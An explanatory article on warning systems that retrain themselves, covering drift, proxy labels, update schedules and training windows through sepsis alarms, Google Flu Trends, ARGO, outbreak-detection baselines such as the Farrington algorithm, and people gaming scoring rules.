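# Warning systems that retrain themselves: drift, wrong targets and how to catch them

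## What a self-retraining warning system is

A warning system turns incoming data into a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a set threshold. Hospitals use such systems to find patients whose condition is about to worsen, and banks use them to find borrowers about to default. Tax offices use them to select claims for closer review, as the Dutch tax office did with childcare benefits. The score comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases. In a self-retraining system, operators or automated software continue to refit the model to newer cases after launch and replace the old version with the new one.

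A hypothetical hospital has about 10,000 inpatient stays a year. In roughly 3% of them, the patient develops sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. The hospital's alarm uses a model to estimate each ward patient's chance of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the estimate is high. On the first of every month, the hospital retrains the model on the latest twelve months of completed stays.

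These figures are close to real ones. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an alarm that Cooper and colleagues built for a 255-bed community hospital from 10,792 stays, 339 of them with sepsis. Their model used only six clinical variables in a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a much larger ward alarm, which uses many decision trees fitted to 901,491 admissions to predict transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours.

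### Fixed lists of indicators

An indicator is a measured quantity that the system uses as a sign of coming trouble. For most of the history of warning, experts chose the indicators, and the list changed only when somebody revised it. Military intelligence has the best-documented lists. According to Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), US agencies began compiling them in about 1948 to record what the Soviet Union might do before it started a war. The analysts drew on general logic (any army has to bring up supplies), what they knew of Soviet doctrine, and Soviet behaviour in recent crises. They revised the lists by hand, refining a number of the Warsaw Pact entries, for instance, after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Grabo, who spent three decades in this work, called the indicator list "a tool but not a panacea" and held that ticking off items had never produced a warning.

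Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a Soviet list as well, a KGB catalogue of 1984/85 with 292 indicators of a surprise nuclear missile attack, some of which concerned the White House parking lot. The KGB also ran a computer program, VRYAN. The PFIAB, a board that advises the US president on intelligence, described it in 1990 as a way to measure the balance of forces and to warn when Soviet relative strength had fallen too far. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's figure of over 40,000 weighted elements in the program's database. Nobody had ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack, so the KGB had no outcomes to fit the weights to, and they must have come from somebody's judgement.

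Hospitals also use fixed lists, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which gives points for blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. According to *MEWS++*, people usually define the scoring rules by hand, they choose the trigger values empirically, and they set thresholds so low that they cause many false alarms.

A fixed list goes out of date, but it changes only when a person edits it, and anyone can read the edit. A retrained model keeps up with recent cases, at least in principle, but no person writes its new weights. Which is better depends a good deal on how often the event happens. The example hospital has 300 cases of sepsis a year. Grabo thought that a real warning crisis happened perhaps twice a decade, which is far too rare to fit a model.

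That scarcity still holds back strategic warning, the branch of intelligence that tries to alert governments to attacks and upheavals. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found the work still mainly in human hands and no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They proposed a set of models that agencies would continuously retrain and re-weight, as an aid to analysts. Forecasting of armed conflict in general has got further, probably because there is so much more of it to count. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly forecasts of violent events for the next six four-week periods, published with the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and PRIO's *VIEWS* gives monthly predictions of conflict deaths up to 36 months ahead. (A new forecast does not imply a new model. The same locked formula can turn out a fresh number every week.)

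### The loop, step by step

A woman at the example hospital is on the third day after an operation. At two in the afternoon, a nurse enters a raised heart rate and the laboratory returns a blood test. The alarm recomputes her score, as it does often. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes an 800-bed centre in Louisiana whose sepsis model issues a score every 20 minutes. The woman's new score is 0.17, above the threshold of 0.10, so the nurse's screen shows an alert at once.

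Somebody then acts within minutes or hours. The nurse may call a doctor, or a doctor elsewhere may step in. *UCHealth's virtual health center* describes a Colorado programme in which physicians at a remote centre can order fluids and antibiotics. The patient goes home nine days later. Some weeks after that, the hospital's coders enter her final diagnoses. Whether these include a sepsis code becomes her label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. At the start of a later month, the software adds her stay to the training data and refits the model, and the new version goes live.

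Most of these steps are quick, and timings from online advertising suggest that refitting can be among the quickest. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), training and evaluating a set of click-prediction models from scratch took 20 to 25 minutes on a small virtual machine, and adjusting only their outputs took one to three seconds.

The slow step is getting the labels. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a model close to the example hospital's alarm, which predicted whether COVID-19 patients at a New York hospital group would survive for 28 days. The researchers had to leave out everyone admitted after 3 April 2022 because 28 days had not yet passed for those patients. QRISK, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, needs ten years for a complete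 label. Grabo and her fellow intelligence analysts had a similar problem with shorter delays, since reports could reach them days or weeks after the event.

If coding takes a month, the refit of 1 June can use stays only up to the end of April. The average stay in its twelve-month window then dates from last autumn. Even with monthly retraining, the average stay is therefore seven months old at the refit and eight months old when the next version replaces it.

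A second complication is that somebody acts on the alert before the outcome occurs. If antibiotics stop the infection in time, the record shows a high score and no sepsis, and the next refit counts a useful alert as a mistake. Engineers call it a feedback loop when a system's alerts change the data on which it is next trained. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2021) warn in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, a guide to running machine-learning systems in industry, that such loops can make a system unstable.

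### Measuring how well the alarm works

Suppose the hospital counts each of its 10,000 stays once and compares alerts with labels.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis recorded | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| No sepsis recorded | 582 | 9,118 | 9,700 |
| Total | 762 | 9,238 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off an alert, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Specificity is the share of stays without the outcome that set off no alert, here 9,118 of 9,700, or 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 180 of 762, or 24%. That last figure is low despite the 94% specificity because of the base rate. Stays without sepsis outnumber stays with it by 32 to 1, so even a 6% error rate among them produces about three times as many false alerts as true ones.

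All three figures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, but the AUROC does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Cooper and colleagues' alarm reached about 0.85. However, the AUROC is a poor guide to the burden on staff. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, version 2 of the Epic sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 but still had a low positive predictive value.

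Calibration is how closely scores match observed frequencies. Of patients with a score of 0.10, about one in ten should develop sepsis. Calibration can worsen even when ranking doesn't. Halving every score, for example, leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it measures only ranking, but makes every estimate wrong. Levy and colleagues saw a milder case in real data when they tested an unchanged model first at one hospital and then on later patients at twelve. Its AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.758, while its calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and observed risk, rose from 0.047 to 0.119. Some of that may reflect the change of hospitals, but 28-day survival had also risen from 77% to 89%, and the model had been fitted to data from the early months of the pandemic, before that improvement.

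Lead time is the interval between the alert and the event, or the moment when staff would have noticed anyway. None of the other measures capture it, so an alert that arrives ten minutes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics still counts among the 180. Lead times also vary widely. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had been in position since early May, while the preparations against Hungary in 1956 took a few days. Grabo reports that most indicator lists stopped sorting their entries into long-range and short-range signs because of cases like these.

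### What an update can change

The smallest update moves the threshold and leaves every score unchanged. If the hospital raises the threshold until specificity reaches 97%, sensitivity drops to 47%. False alerts halve to 291, but the alarm catches 141 cases instead of 180. A third of its alerts are now right. A ward short of nurses might accept that trade, though the model itself is no better.

Recalibration adjusts the scores so that they match observed frequencies, without refitting the rest of the model. The usual form has two numbers:

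logit(new score) = *a* + *b* × logit(old score), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The intercept *a* moves all risks up or down together, and the slope *b* spreads them out or pulls them closer together. As long as *b* is positive, patients' risk ranking stays the same. When Levy and colleagues updated only the intercept as the pandemic went on, calibration error fell from 0.119 to 0.021. Updating both the intercept and slope brought it to 0.016, and re-estimating all the weights lowered it only slightly further, to 0.014.

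Refitting the weights, the next level up, changes how much each indicator counts. It can correct errors that recalibration can't, but it needs more cases because it has more numbers to estimate. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that a full refit on 250 new labels, of which typically 19 to 27 were suicide attempts, lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the old score alone. The example hospital sees a similar number of sepsis cases in a month, about 25, which is why it refits on twelve months of stays. Another remedy is to average the old and new models. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) does this in a simulation of heart-disease prevention, giving the two models equal weight once 5,000 patients have come through and the new one more weight after that.

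A deeper update changes which indicators the system uses. This can change who gets an alert even when average performance looks fine. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated such updates with records from two US academic centres and found that adding laboratory results changed which patients triggered alerts and caused some alerts to be lost. The study was retrospective, so it shows missed alerts but can't show that anyone was harmed.

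The deepest change is to the tuning procedure itself, which determines what kind of model to fit, how to fill in missing values and how long a window to use. *AutoPrognosis 2.0* describes software that automatically searches for the best configuration and can search again when the data change. After such an update, the new version may have little in common with the old one.

According to *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026), an update to a logistic risk model removes the systematic error up to the update's own level and leaves any deeper error. Recalibration uses only the old score, so if two patients both score 0.10 and one is in much greater danger because of something the model never measured, every recalibration will give them equal scores again. The paper also warns that an update needs to be checked on new data, because the errors it was fitted to remove will always seem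 to be gone in the data used for the update.

### When updates happen

A locked model does not change until its makers release a new version. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, went twelve years without an update. Scheduled updating happens at fixed intervals, every year for QRISK and every month for the example hospital's alarm. Triggered updating happens only when a check finds a fault. Levy and colleagues checked their model on the latest 2,000 patients each time 500 new ones had come in, and updated it only when the calibration error exceeded 0.03. Continuous updating adjusts the model with every new case or small batch, whether or not anything seems wrong.

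In two medical datasets, models updated only when triggered were better calibrated than models updated more often. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises work by Davis and colleagues, who compared triggered updating with yearly retraining for a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the triggered version needed one retraining and two recalibrations, and was better calibrated. In the COVID-19 study, a logistic regression that updated at every step ended with a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.015 for the version that updated only when triggered. The comparison might well come out differently in a setting that changes by the hour, but every update also risks fitting noise.

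The release gate is the test that decides whether an updated version replaces the current one, whatever triggered the update. Studer and colleagues recommend evaluating every update afresh, comparing it with earlier versions, and keeping a way to return to the previous model. In its sepsis trial, *AEGIS*, a system for governing medical AI, rejected any version with a sensitivity below 65%, so the example hospital's alarm, at 60%, would not have passed.

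### Drift, and a fault that needs no drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them. Here, *x* stands for the indicators and *y* for the label.

- Drift in the inputs is a change in P(*x*), the mix of cases. The hospital opens a ward for older patients, or winter comes. Voutaz (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, mentions surveillance models for thermal cameras that suffer greatly from seasonal changes in temperature and humidity.
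- Drift in the outcome rate is a change in P(*y*). *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a model of cardiovascular risk began to over-predict, though not by much, in line with a long decline in the disease in UK primary care.
- Drift in the relation is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the risk that goes with a given set of readings. A vaccine can lower the danger that an old patient with a high lactate level is in. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, probably suffered from this kind of drift when people's searching habits changed.
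- Drift in measurement is a change in how *x* or *y* gets into the record while the patients stay the same. Studer and colleagues give the examples of sensors that age and of a software update that changes a signal's units. If the laboratory switched creatinine, a marker of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a normal reading of 1 would become 88 overnight.

The categories overlap, because the outcome rate is the average of P(*y* | *x*) over the mix of cases and can change only if the mix or the relation changes. A change in the outcome rate still deserves its own category because it can make alerts less reliable even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the sepsis rate in the example halves to 1.5%, the alarm gives 90 true alerts and 591 false ones, and the share of alerts that are right drops from 24% to 13%.

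Even if the patients, the treatments and the laboratory all stay the same for ten years, the alarm can still be wrong, because the label may not match the target, which is the event or harm that the operators want to be warned of. Here the target is sepsis that doctors could still treat, and the label is a code in a discharge record. A label that stands in for the target but differs from it in some cases is a proxy, and nearly every warning system has one. The European Commission's conflict model, as Voutaz describes it, counts a country as in conflict if a conflict there causes more than 25 battle-related deaths in a year, so it counts a country with 25 such deaths as at peace. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that the Epic Sepsis Model had picked up clinicians' suspicion of sepsis more than the physiology of the disease.

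In the example hospital, suppose another 60 patients a year have sepsis that nobody recognises, so their records contain no sepsis code. The alarm sounds for 12 of them, but busy staff dismiss those alerts along with the many wrong ones. Sensitivity is 60% when measured against the labels, but 53% (192 out of 360) when measured against the target. No drift test will detect this difference, because nothing has drifted. At the monthly refits, the 12 correct alerts enter the training data as false alarms, which lowers the scores of similar patients in future.

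## Changes in the world, and what retraining does with them

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends ran from 2008 to 2015 and is probably the best-documented case of a warning system that drift undermined. Its label was the weekly percentage of doctor visits in which the patient had a flu-like illness, as reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC takes one to two weeks to publish that figure, and Google wanted to estimate it within about a day from people's searches.

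Nobody picked the indicators by hand. For each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States, software tested how well that search alone reproduced the CDC's figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million small models. The engineers kept the 45 best searches, because that number gave the closest fit to data they had held back. The final model combined them into a single quantity:

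logit(*I*) = *α* × logit(*Q*) + error,

where *I* is the share of visits for flu-like illness and *Q* is the share of all searches that matched one of the 45. On 42 later weeks that had played no part in the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The engineers had only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) to choose among 50 million candidate searches. With so many candidates and so little data, some searches will match flu rates by chance, and others will match because they peak in the same season. Searches about high school basketball made the top 100. They missed the final 45, but the method could not distinguish searches related to flu from those that were only seasonal.

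The H1N1 pandemic tested this in the spring of 2009, when seasonal flu should have been over. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the model put the first wave's national peak at 1.5% of visits, while the CDC measured 2.7%. The model registered only about 3% of the wave's illness above the usual level for the time of year. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, traced much of the error to searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which made up 48% of the model's search volume. People made fewer of these searches during the pandemic than the old relation implied.

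Google refitted the model in September 2009 on data that included the first wave. The new version used about 160 searches and shared 11 with the old one. Its correlation with the CDC's figures for the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original, but that is weak evidence because those weeks were in the new version's training data. The second wave was a fairer test because most of it came after the refit. The new version's typical error during that wave was less than a third of the original's.

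Then, from August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Olson and colleagues found that its estimate for the peak of the 2012–13 season was 10.6%, against a measured 6.1%, and that the estimated peak came three weeks late. Alarming news coverage that led healthy people to search, a common explanation, may have contributed in 2012–13, but it can't account for two years of overestimates. The refitted model had also reproduced earlier flu scares without such errors.

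Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. The company announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. If the new features prompted those searches, the same amount of flu produced more flu searches than before, so the relation between indicator and label had drifted. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the full list of search terms.

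The errors were also avoidable. A simple projection from old CDC reports had an average error of 0.31 percentage points over the period, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends, and combining the two reduced it to 0.23. Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google updated its models every year. But Google was still using the September 2009 version for its US estimates in March 2013, and according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the next recalibration was for the 2013–14 season.

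### A flu model that refits every week

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built ARGO, a model that refits every week on the latest 104 weeks of data. It uses the CDC's figures for the past 52 weeks and the volumes of 100 searches, each with its own weight. Ordinary regression can't estimate these 152 weights from 104 data points, so ARGO adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. In an average week, 14 of the 100 searches kept a nonzero weight.

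Yang and colleagues compared the models by their error relative to a forecast that repeats last week's CDC figure. A value of 1 means the model did no better than that forecast, and lower values are better.

| | March 2009 – July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Google Flu Trends, version of October 2014 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| Google Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures, refitted weekly | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
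| The last three CDC figures alone, refitted weekly | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |

Most of the improvement over Google Flu Trends came from adding recent CDC figures and refitting, which cut the relative error from 2.22 to 0.91. That combination still did worse than the naive forecaster in 2012–13 because it used Google's estimate as a single number and could only scale it up or down, whereas ARGO could drop individual searches that had become misleading.

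When the pandemic began, ARGO's estimate was at first too low, because the history of past seasons pulled it towards the usual level for spring. The next refit moved weight from that history to the searches. A surge of searches also caused an error at the 2012–13 peak, but ARGO was only one week late, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends.

These results are retrospective, though Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the CDC's figures as first published, before revisions, and got nearly the same accuracy. ARGO predicted week-to-week changes less well, and those matter a lot in a warning. In 2011–12 its correlation with those changes was 0.29, against 0.48 for Google Flu Trends. The approach also depends on a label that arrives within a week or two. Weekly refitting would help much less at the example hospital, where sepsis codes take a month, and would do very little for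 a ten-year heart-risk score.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Hospitals went through a much faster change in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and kept the threshold constant.

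Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, and 1,363 (21%) set off an alert. So alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April after nurses complained that there were too many.

Part of the jump from 9% to 21% came from a change in the mix of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the people who stayed away were mostly the less sick ones. But even if none of them would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to 14%, based on the original 953 alerts. The rest of the rise must come from sicker patients, or from COVID-19 patients whose readings resembled sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, so the study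 shows a heavier load on nurses but not how much the model's accuracy suffered.

Monthly retraining would have been too slow to help. Because of the example hospital's coding delay, the refit of 1 May 2020 could have used stays only up to the end of March, so its twelve months of training data would have included only a few weeks of the pandemic. The model would also have been slow to adjust to later changes, because the stays of April 2020 would have remained in the training data until the refit of 1 June 2021, even if conditions on the wards had changed by then.

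### How long should the window be?

A longer training window averages out more noise but includes older data. For the simplest possible model, a plain average, the best compromise has a formula. Suppose the hospital wants to know the current level of some monthly rate that moves steadily by *d* a month, and each month's figure has random noise with standard deviation *σ*. An average over the last *w* months has a noise variance of *σ*²/*w*. The data in it are on average about *w*/2 months old, so the estimate lags behind the true level by about *dw*/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

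*σ*²/*w* + *d*²*w*²/4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *w*³ = 2*σ*²/*d*² for the best window *w*. With noise of 1 percentage point and drift of 0.1 point a month, *w* is the cube root of 200, or about six months.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 6 months | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 12 months | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 24 months | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.48 |

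The operators don't need to know the rate of drift very precisely. If the drift is twice as fast, the best window shrinks only from about six months to about four. Any window between four and eight months gives an error within 15% of the minimum. A window that is far too long gives a much larger error, as the last row shows.

The example hospital's twelve months look reasonable by this measure. It has about 25 sepsis cases among 833 stays a month, so chance alone moves the monthly rate by about 0.6 points. Twelve months is then the best window if the true rate drifts by about 0.02 points a month, or a quarter of a point a year. (This is for estimating one rate. A model with dozens of weights has more noise in each of them and usually needs a longer window.)

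Late labels add error that no choice of window can remove. If the labels in the first example arrive six months late, the average case is *w*/2 + 6 months old. The best window shrinks to about three and a half months, but the smallest achievable error more than triples, from 0.26 to 0.89.

The formula also assumes steady drift, but real change often comes in jumps. After a jump, the best training set is all the data since the jump, however little there is, and finding the jump's date takes a statistical test. Short windows can also miss whole seasons. A six-month window ending on 1 August contains no early winter, so the model may treat the end of the flu season as a lasting improvement. ARGO's two-year window covers each season twice, which is one reason to accept older data than the formula suggests.

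How often to retrain a model is a separate choice from how far back its training data should go. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) used models that forecast computer load at the bank ING to compare monthly retraining with retraining only after a detected change. Accuracy was similar in most cases, but monthly retraining was more accurate where the data changed quickly.

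### When an outbreak becomes the new normal

Data in the window can be recent and accurate but still the wrong data to learn from. Public-health agencies commonly raise an alert when a count is well above its recent average. Suppose a disease averages 10 cases a month, with a standard deviation of 3, and the alert threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, or 16 cases.

An outbreak then causes 30 cases a month for two months. The alarm correctly sounds both times. Both months then enter the twelve-month window that the software uses to calculate the next threshold. The mean rises from 10 to 13.3 and the standard deviation from 3 to about 7.9, so the threshold rises to about 29. If a new outbreak causes 25 cases in a month, two and a half times the normal number, no alarm sounds. The missed month then enters the window, and if it replaces an ordinary one, the threshold rises again,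 to about 31.

Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, found something similar in German data on weekly cases of *Salmonella* Newport, a cause of food poisoning. They ran a simple detection method that takes its baseline from only the previous seven weeks. It caught a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, but the threshold just afterwards was so high that a smaller outbreak would have gone unnoticed. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting*, a study in north-western Ethiopia, tested a threshold of the same kind among other methods, using the mean plus two standard deviations with past outbreaks left in.

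One remedy is to keep suspicious counts out of the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes an animal-health system that automatically filters possible outbreaks out of its historical data. Two of its three detection methods also leave a ten-day gap between the baseline and the test day, so that the early cases of an outbreak can't raise the threshold for later ones.

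### How the Farrington algorithm discounts past outbreaks

The best-known remedy is the Farrington algorithm, named after the statistician Paddy Farrington. A system in England and Wales has used it since the 1990s to monitor weekly counts of many infections. The algorithm works in five steps.

1. It selects past counts from the same time of year, for example the weeks around this one in each of the last several years.
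2. It fits a regression for the expected count *μ*, in the simplest form log *μ* = *α* + *βt*, where *t* is time. The variance is *φμ*, with *φ* at least 1, because disease counts usually vary more than pure chance would imply.
3. It measures how far each past count lies above the fitted line, using a scale on which 1 is roughly one standard deviation.
4. It gives the counts that lie far above the line less weight and fits the regression again.
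5. It calculates an upper limit for the current week from the second fit, and raises an alert if the new count exceeds it.

*An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) reviewed this system to reduce false reports while keeping its power to detect real outbreaks. According to Salmon and colleagues, the improved version uses more of the history, with a seasonal term in the regression. It also ignores the most recent 26 weeks, so an outbreak in progress can't raise its own threshold. It discounts a past week only when the count is more than 2.58 standard deviations above the line, whereas the original began discounting at 1. The original therefore discounted many weeks that were only slightly high, which lowered the threshold and caused false alerts.

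The example of the disease with 10 cases a month illustrates the effect of a simplified version of the weighting. Suppose the history covers five years, with 58 ordinary months and the two outbreak months at 30 cases. Without weights the threshold is 20, so the longer history has already removed most of the distortion. The outbreak months lie about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. If each counts for 1/4.2², or about 6%, of an ordinary month, the threshold falls to just over 16, and an outbreak of 25 cases sets off the alarm.

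The same weighting would fail on the twelve-month window, because down-weighting needs a history long enough for an outbreak to look unusual. The two outbreak months inflate the standard deviation so much that they lie only 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. This is below the cut-off of 2.58, so they keep their full weight.

It also works badly when a rise is permanent. If a better laboratory test doubles the number of recorded cases for good, the algorithm treats the new level as a long outbreak, gives it less weight and goes on raising alerts. A flexible baseline would adjust within months, but it would adjust just as readily to a real epidemic. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the counts alone, so somebody has to find out why the numbers went up.

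Agencies can't easily measure how well any of this works, because nobody has a complete list of past outbreaks. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) got round this by separating twenty years of counts for more than 2,000 diseases into a background series and an outbreak series. It then shifted one series by twelve months and recombined the two to produce realistic data with outbreaks at known dates. Statisticians are still adjusting the weights. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) extended the method to many sites at once, for monitoring sick leave across companies, and gave it a new procedure for reducing the effect of past anomalies.

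### Forgetting rare events

The Farrington algorithm estimates what is normal, so outbreaks distort its baseline and should be left out. A risk model may need those same outbreaks in its data. For example, every unusual case is worth keeping for the example hospital's alarm, because it estimates what sepsis looks like.

A short training window can leave out rare cases. Suppose one stay in a thousand involves a rare form of sepsis with unusual early signs, and the hospital sees about ten of these a year. A twelve-month window gives the model a little to learn from, but a one-month window has a 43% chance of containing no such cases. If it does contain none, nothing in the data leads the retrained model to give the unusual signs any weight, and the next such patient may get a low score. The alarm's average accuracy hardly changes because so few patients are involved, and it may improve if the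 model trained on the shorter window tracks the common cases better.

Rarer events drop out of any practical training window. If Grabo was right that a real warning crisis comes about twice a decade, and crises come at random, then a year's data contains none of them about four times out of five. Google Flu Trends shows how much a model can learn from one rare event. When Yang and colleagues selected searches using data up to March 2009, the list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When they added the first year of the pandemic, nearly all the selected searches concerned flu, because flu outside its usual season had made it possible to distinguish searches about illness from those about winter. By the summer of 2012, the pandemic's first year had dropped out of ARGO's two-year training window, but the list of searches it had helped to select stayed in use.

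Operators can keep rare cases in the training data permanently while ordinary ones expire. They can also combine several models trained on data from different periods. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which engineers train models from different starting dates, give more influence to those that have done best lately, and eventually drop the worst. This works for drift but seems a poor way to retain information about rare events, since a model trained on data from the last pandemic has no advantage in a quiet year and may be dropped first. Old cases can also mislead if treatment has changed. A hospital's sepsis cases from 2010, for example, reflect how doctors treated sepsis then.

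### Adapting without labels

When labels are slow or expensive to get, a system can adapt using only the incoming data, which in machine learning is called test-time adaptation. Many methods treat the model's own predictions as provisional labels, or adjust its weights to make its predictions more confident. This can work well over a short period. For instance, if a camera's pictures turn hazy, the model can update its baseline for a normal picture and still recognise most objects.

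A system that retrains on its own output can amplify its own errors. Most of the example hospital's alerts are false. If the software treated every alert as a confirmed case, it would estimate that 7.6% of patients get sepsis, when the true rate is 3%. The next version, recalibrated to that figure, would give higher scores and raise more alerts, pushing the apparent rate up again. Rewarding confidence has a similar flaw, because a model can be perfectly confident by giving every case the same answer.

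Press, Schneider and colleagues measured this in *RDumb* (2023), using image-recognition models and a long stream of pictures with slowly changing blur, noise and weather effects. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than a model that had never adapted, including some designed to prevent collapse. The paper's own method simply reset the model to its original state at regular intervals, and it matched or beat the others.

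Resetting works because it limits how long an error can build up. But it also discards whatever the model has correctly learned since the last reset, so it suits conditions that come and go better than permanent change. Warning systems need extra care because a model that drifts towards predicting "no sepsis" for everyone would be 97% accurate but give no alerts. Even a small set of true labels, such as a few hundred records that doctors review each month, would reveal this quickly.

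### When the people being watched respond

The changes discussed so far, such as the spread of COVID-19 among patients monitored for sepsis, happened independently of the warning system. But borrowers, taxpayers and fraudsters may know or guess what a system looks for and change their behaviour accordingly. Even White House staff could easily have exploited the KGB's interest in their parking lot if they had known about it.

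The theory of strategic classification treats this as a game in which the operator sets a rule and people then change their indicators if the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a bank flags any loan applicant whose savings record earns fewer than 50 points. Avoiding the flag is worth €100 to an applicant, and raising the record by one point costs €10. Applicants with between 40 and 50 points will then raise their records to 50, and the bank will clear people it meant to flag. If the bank knows the costs, it can move the cut-off to 60, which only applicants who started with 50 or more will find it worthwhile to reach. The bank then flags the people it originally meant to flag, but applicants who started with between 50 and 60 points now have to pay to avoid a flag they used to avoid for free.

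In practice, how hard it is to change an indicator varies between people and between indicators, so the indicator comes to measure partly who can change it easily. As it predicts less well, retraining will reduce its weight. That helps until people learn how the new version works.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tried to allow in advance for people changing their behaviour to suit the rules. They ran a field experiment in Kenya with rules that judged people by how they used their mobile phones, as some digital lenders do, and gave participants money to change their behaviour. They estimated how hard each habit was to change, and gave less weight to those that people could easily fake. When participants knew how the rules worked, these rules outperformed ones from ordinary machine learning. An easily faked indicator may be the best predictor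 in past data, so a bank's model built this way will usually do slightly worse in a test on old records from before anyone had a reason to game it.

Computer security has dealt with this problem for longer. People who write malicious software can often test a new version against current detectors before releasing it, so next month's data depend partly on this month's detector. Bošanský and colleagues cite two studies of spam filters that give an idea of the damage. In one, a standard measure of accuracy fell over time by up to 17% for ordinary filters and up to 7% for filters trained to expect evasion. In the other, an ordinary filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% in four years, while a filter designed with an opponent in mind stayed above 95%.

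Those comparisons may overstate the benefit of the defences, because a real operator would retrain the ordinary filter too. Bošanský and colleagues, most of them at the antivirus company Avast, therefore compared their defences with a regularly retrained detector. They did most of the work in 2022. Their first defence was to train on altered malware that the current detector would miss. This made the detector more robust against such alterations, but malware authors generally went on to make different ones. The second defence learned how each family of malware had changed in the past and applied similar changes to recent samples. At a fixed rate of false alarms, this raised the share of malware detected in Avast's own files by up to 10% in some cases, but the gain on a public dataset was minor.

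Retraining also lets opponents influence the model itself, even unintentionally, because some of them supply the data it learns from. When a bank misses a fraud, it records the transaction as honest, and the next version of the model learns that similar transactions are safe. When someone deliberately misleads the model this way, it is called data poisoning.

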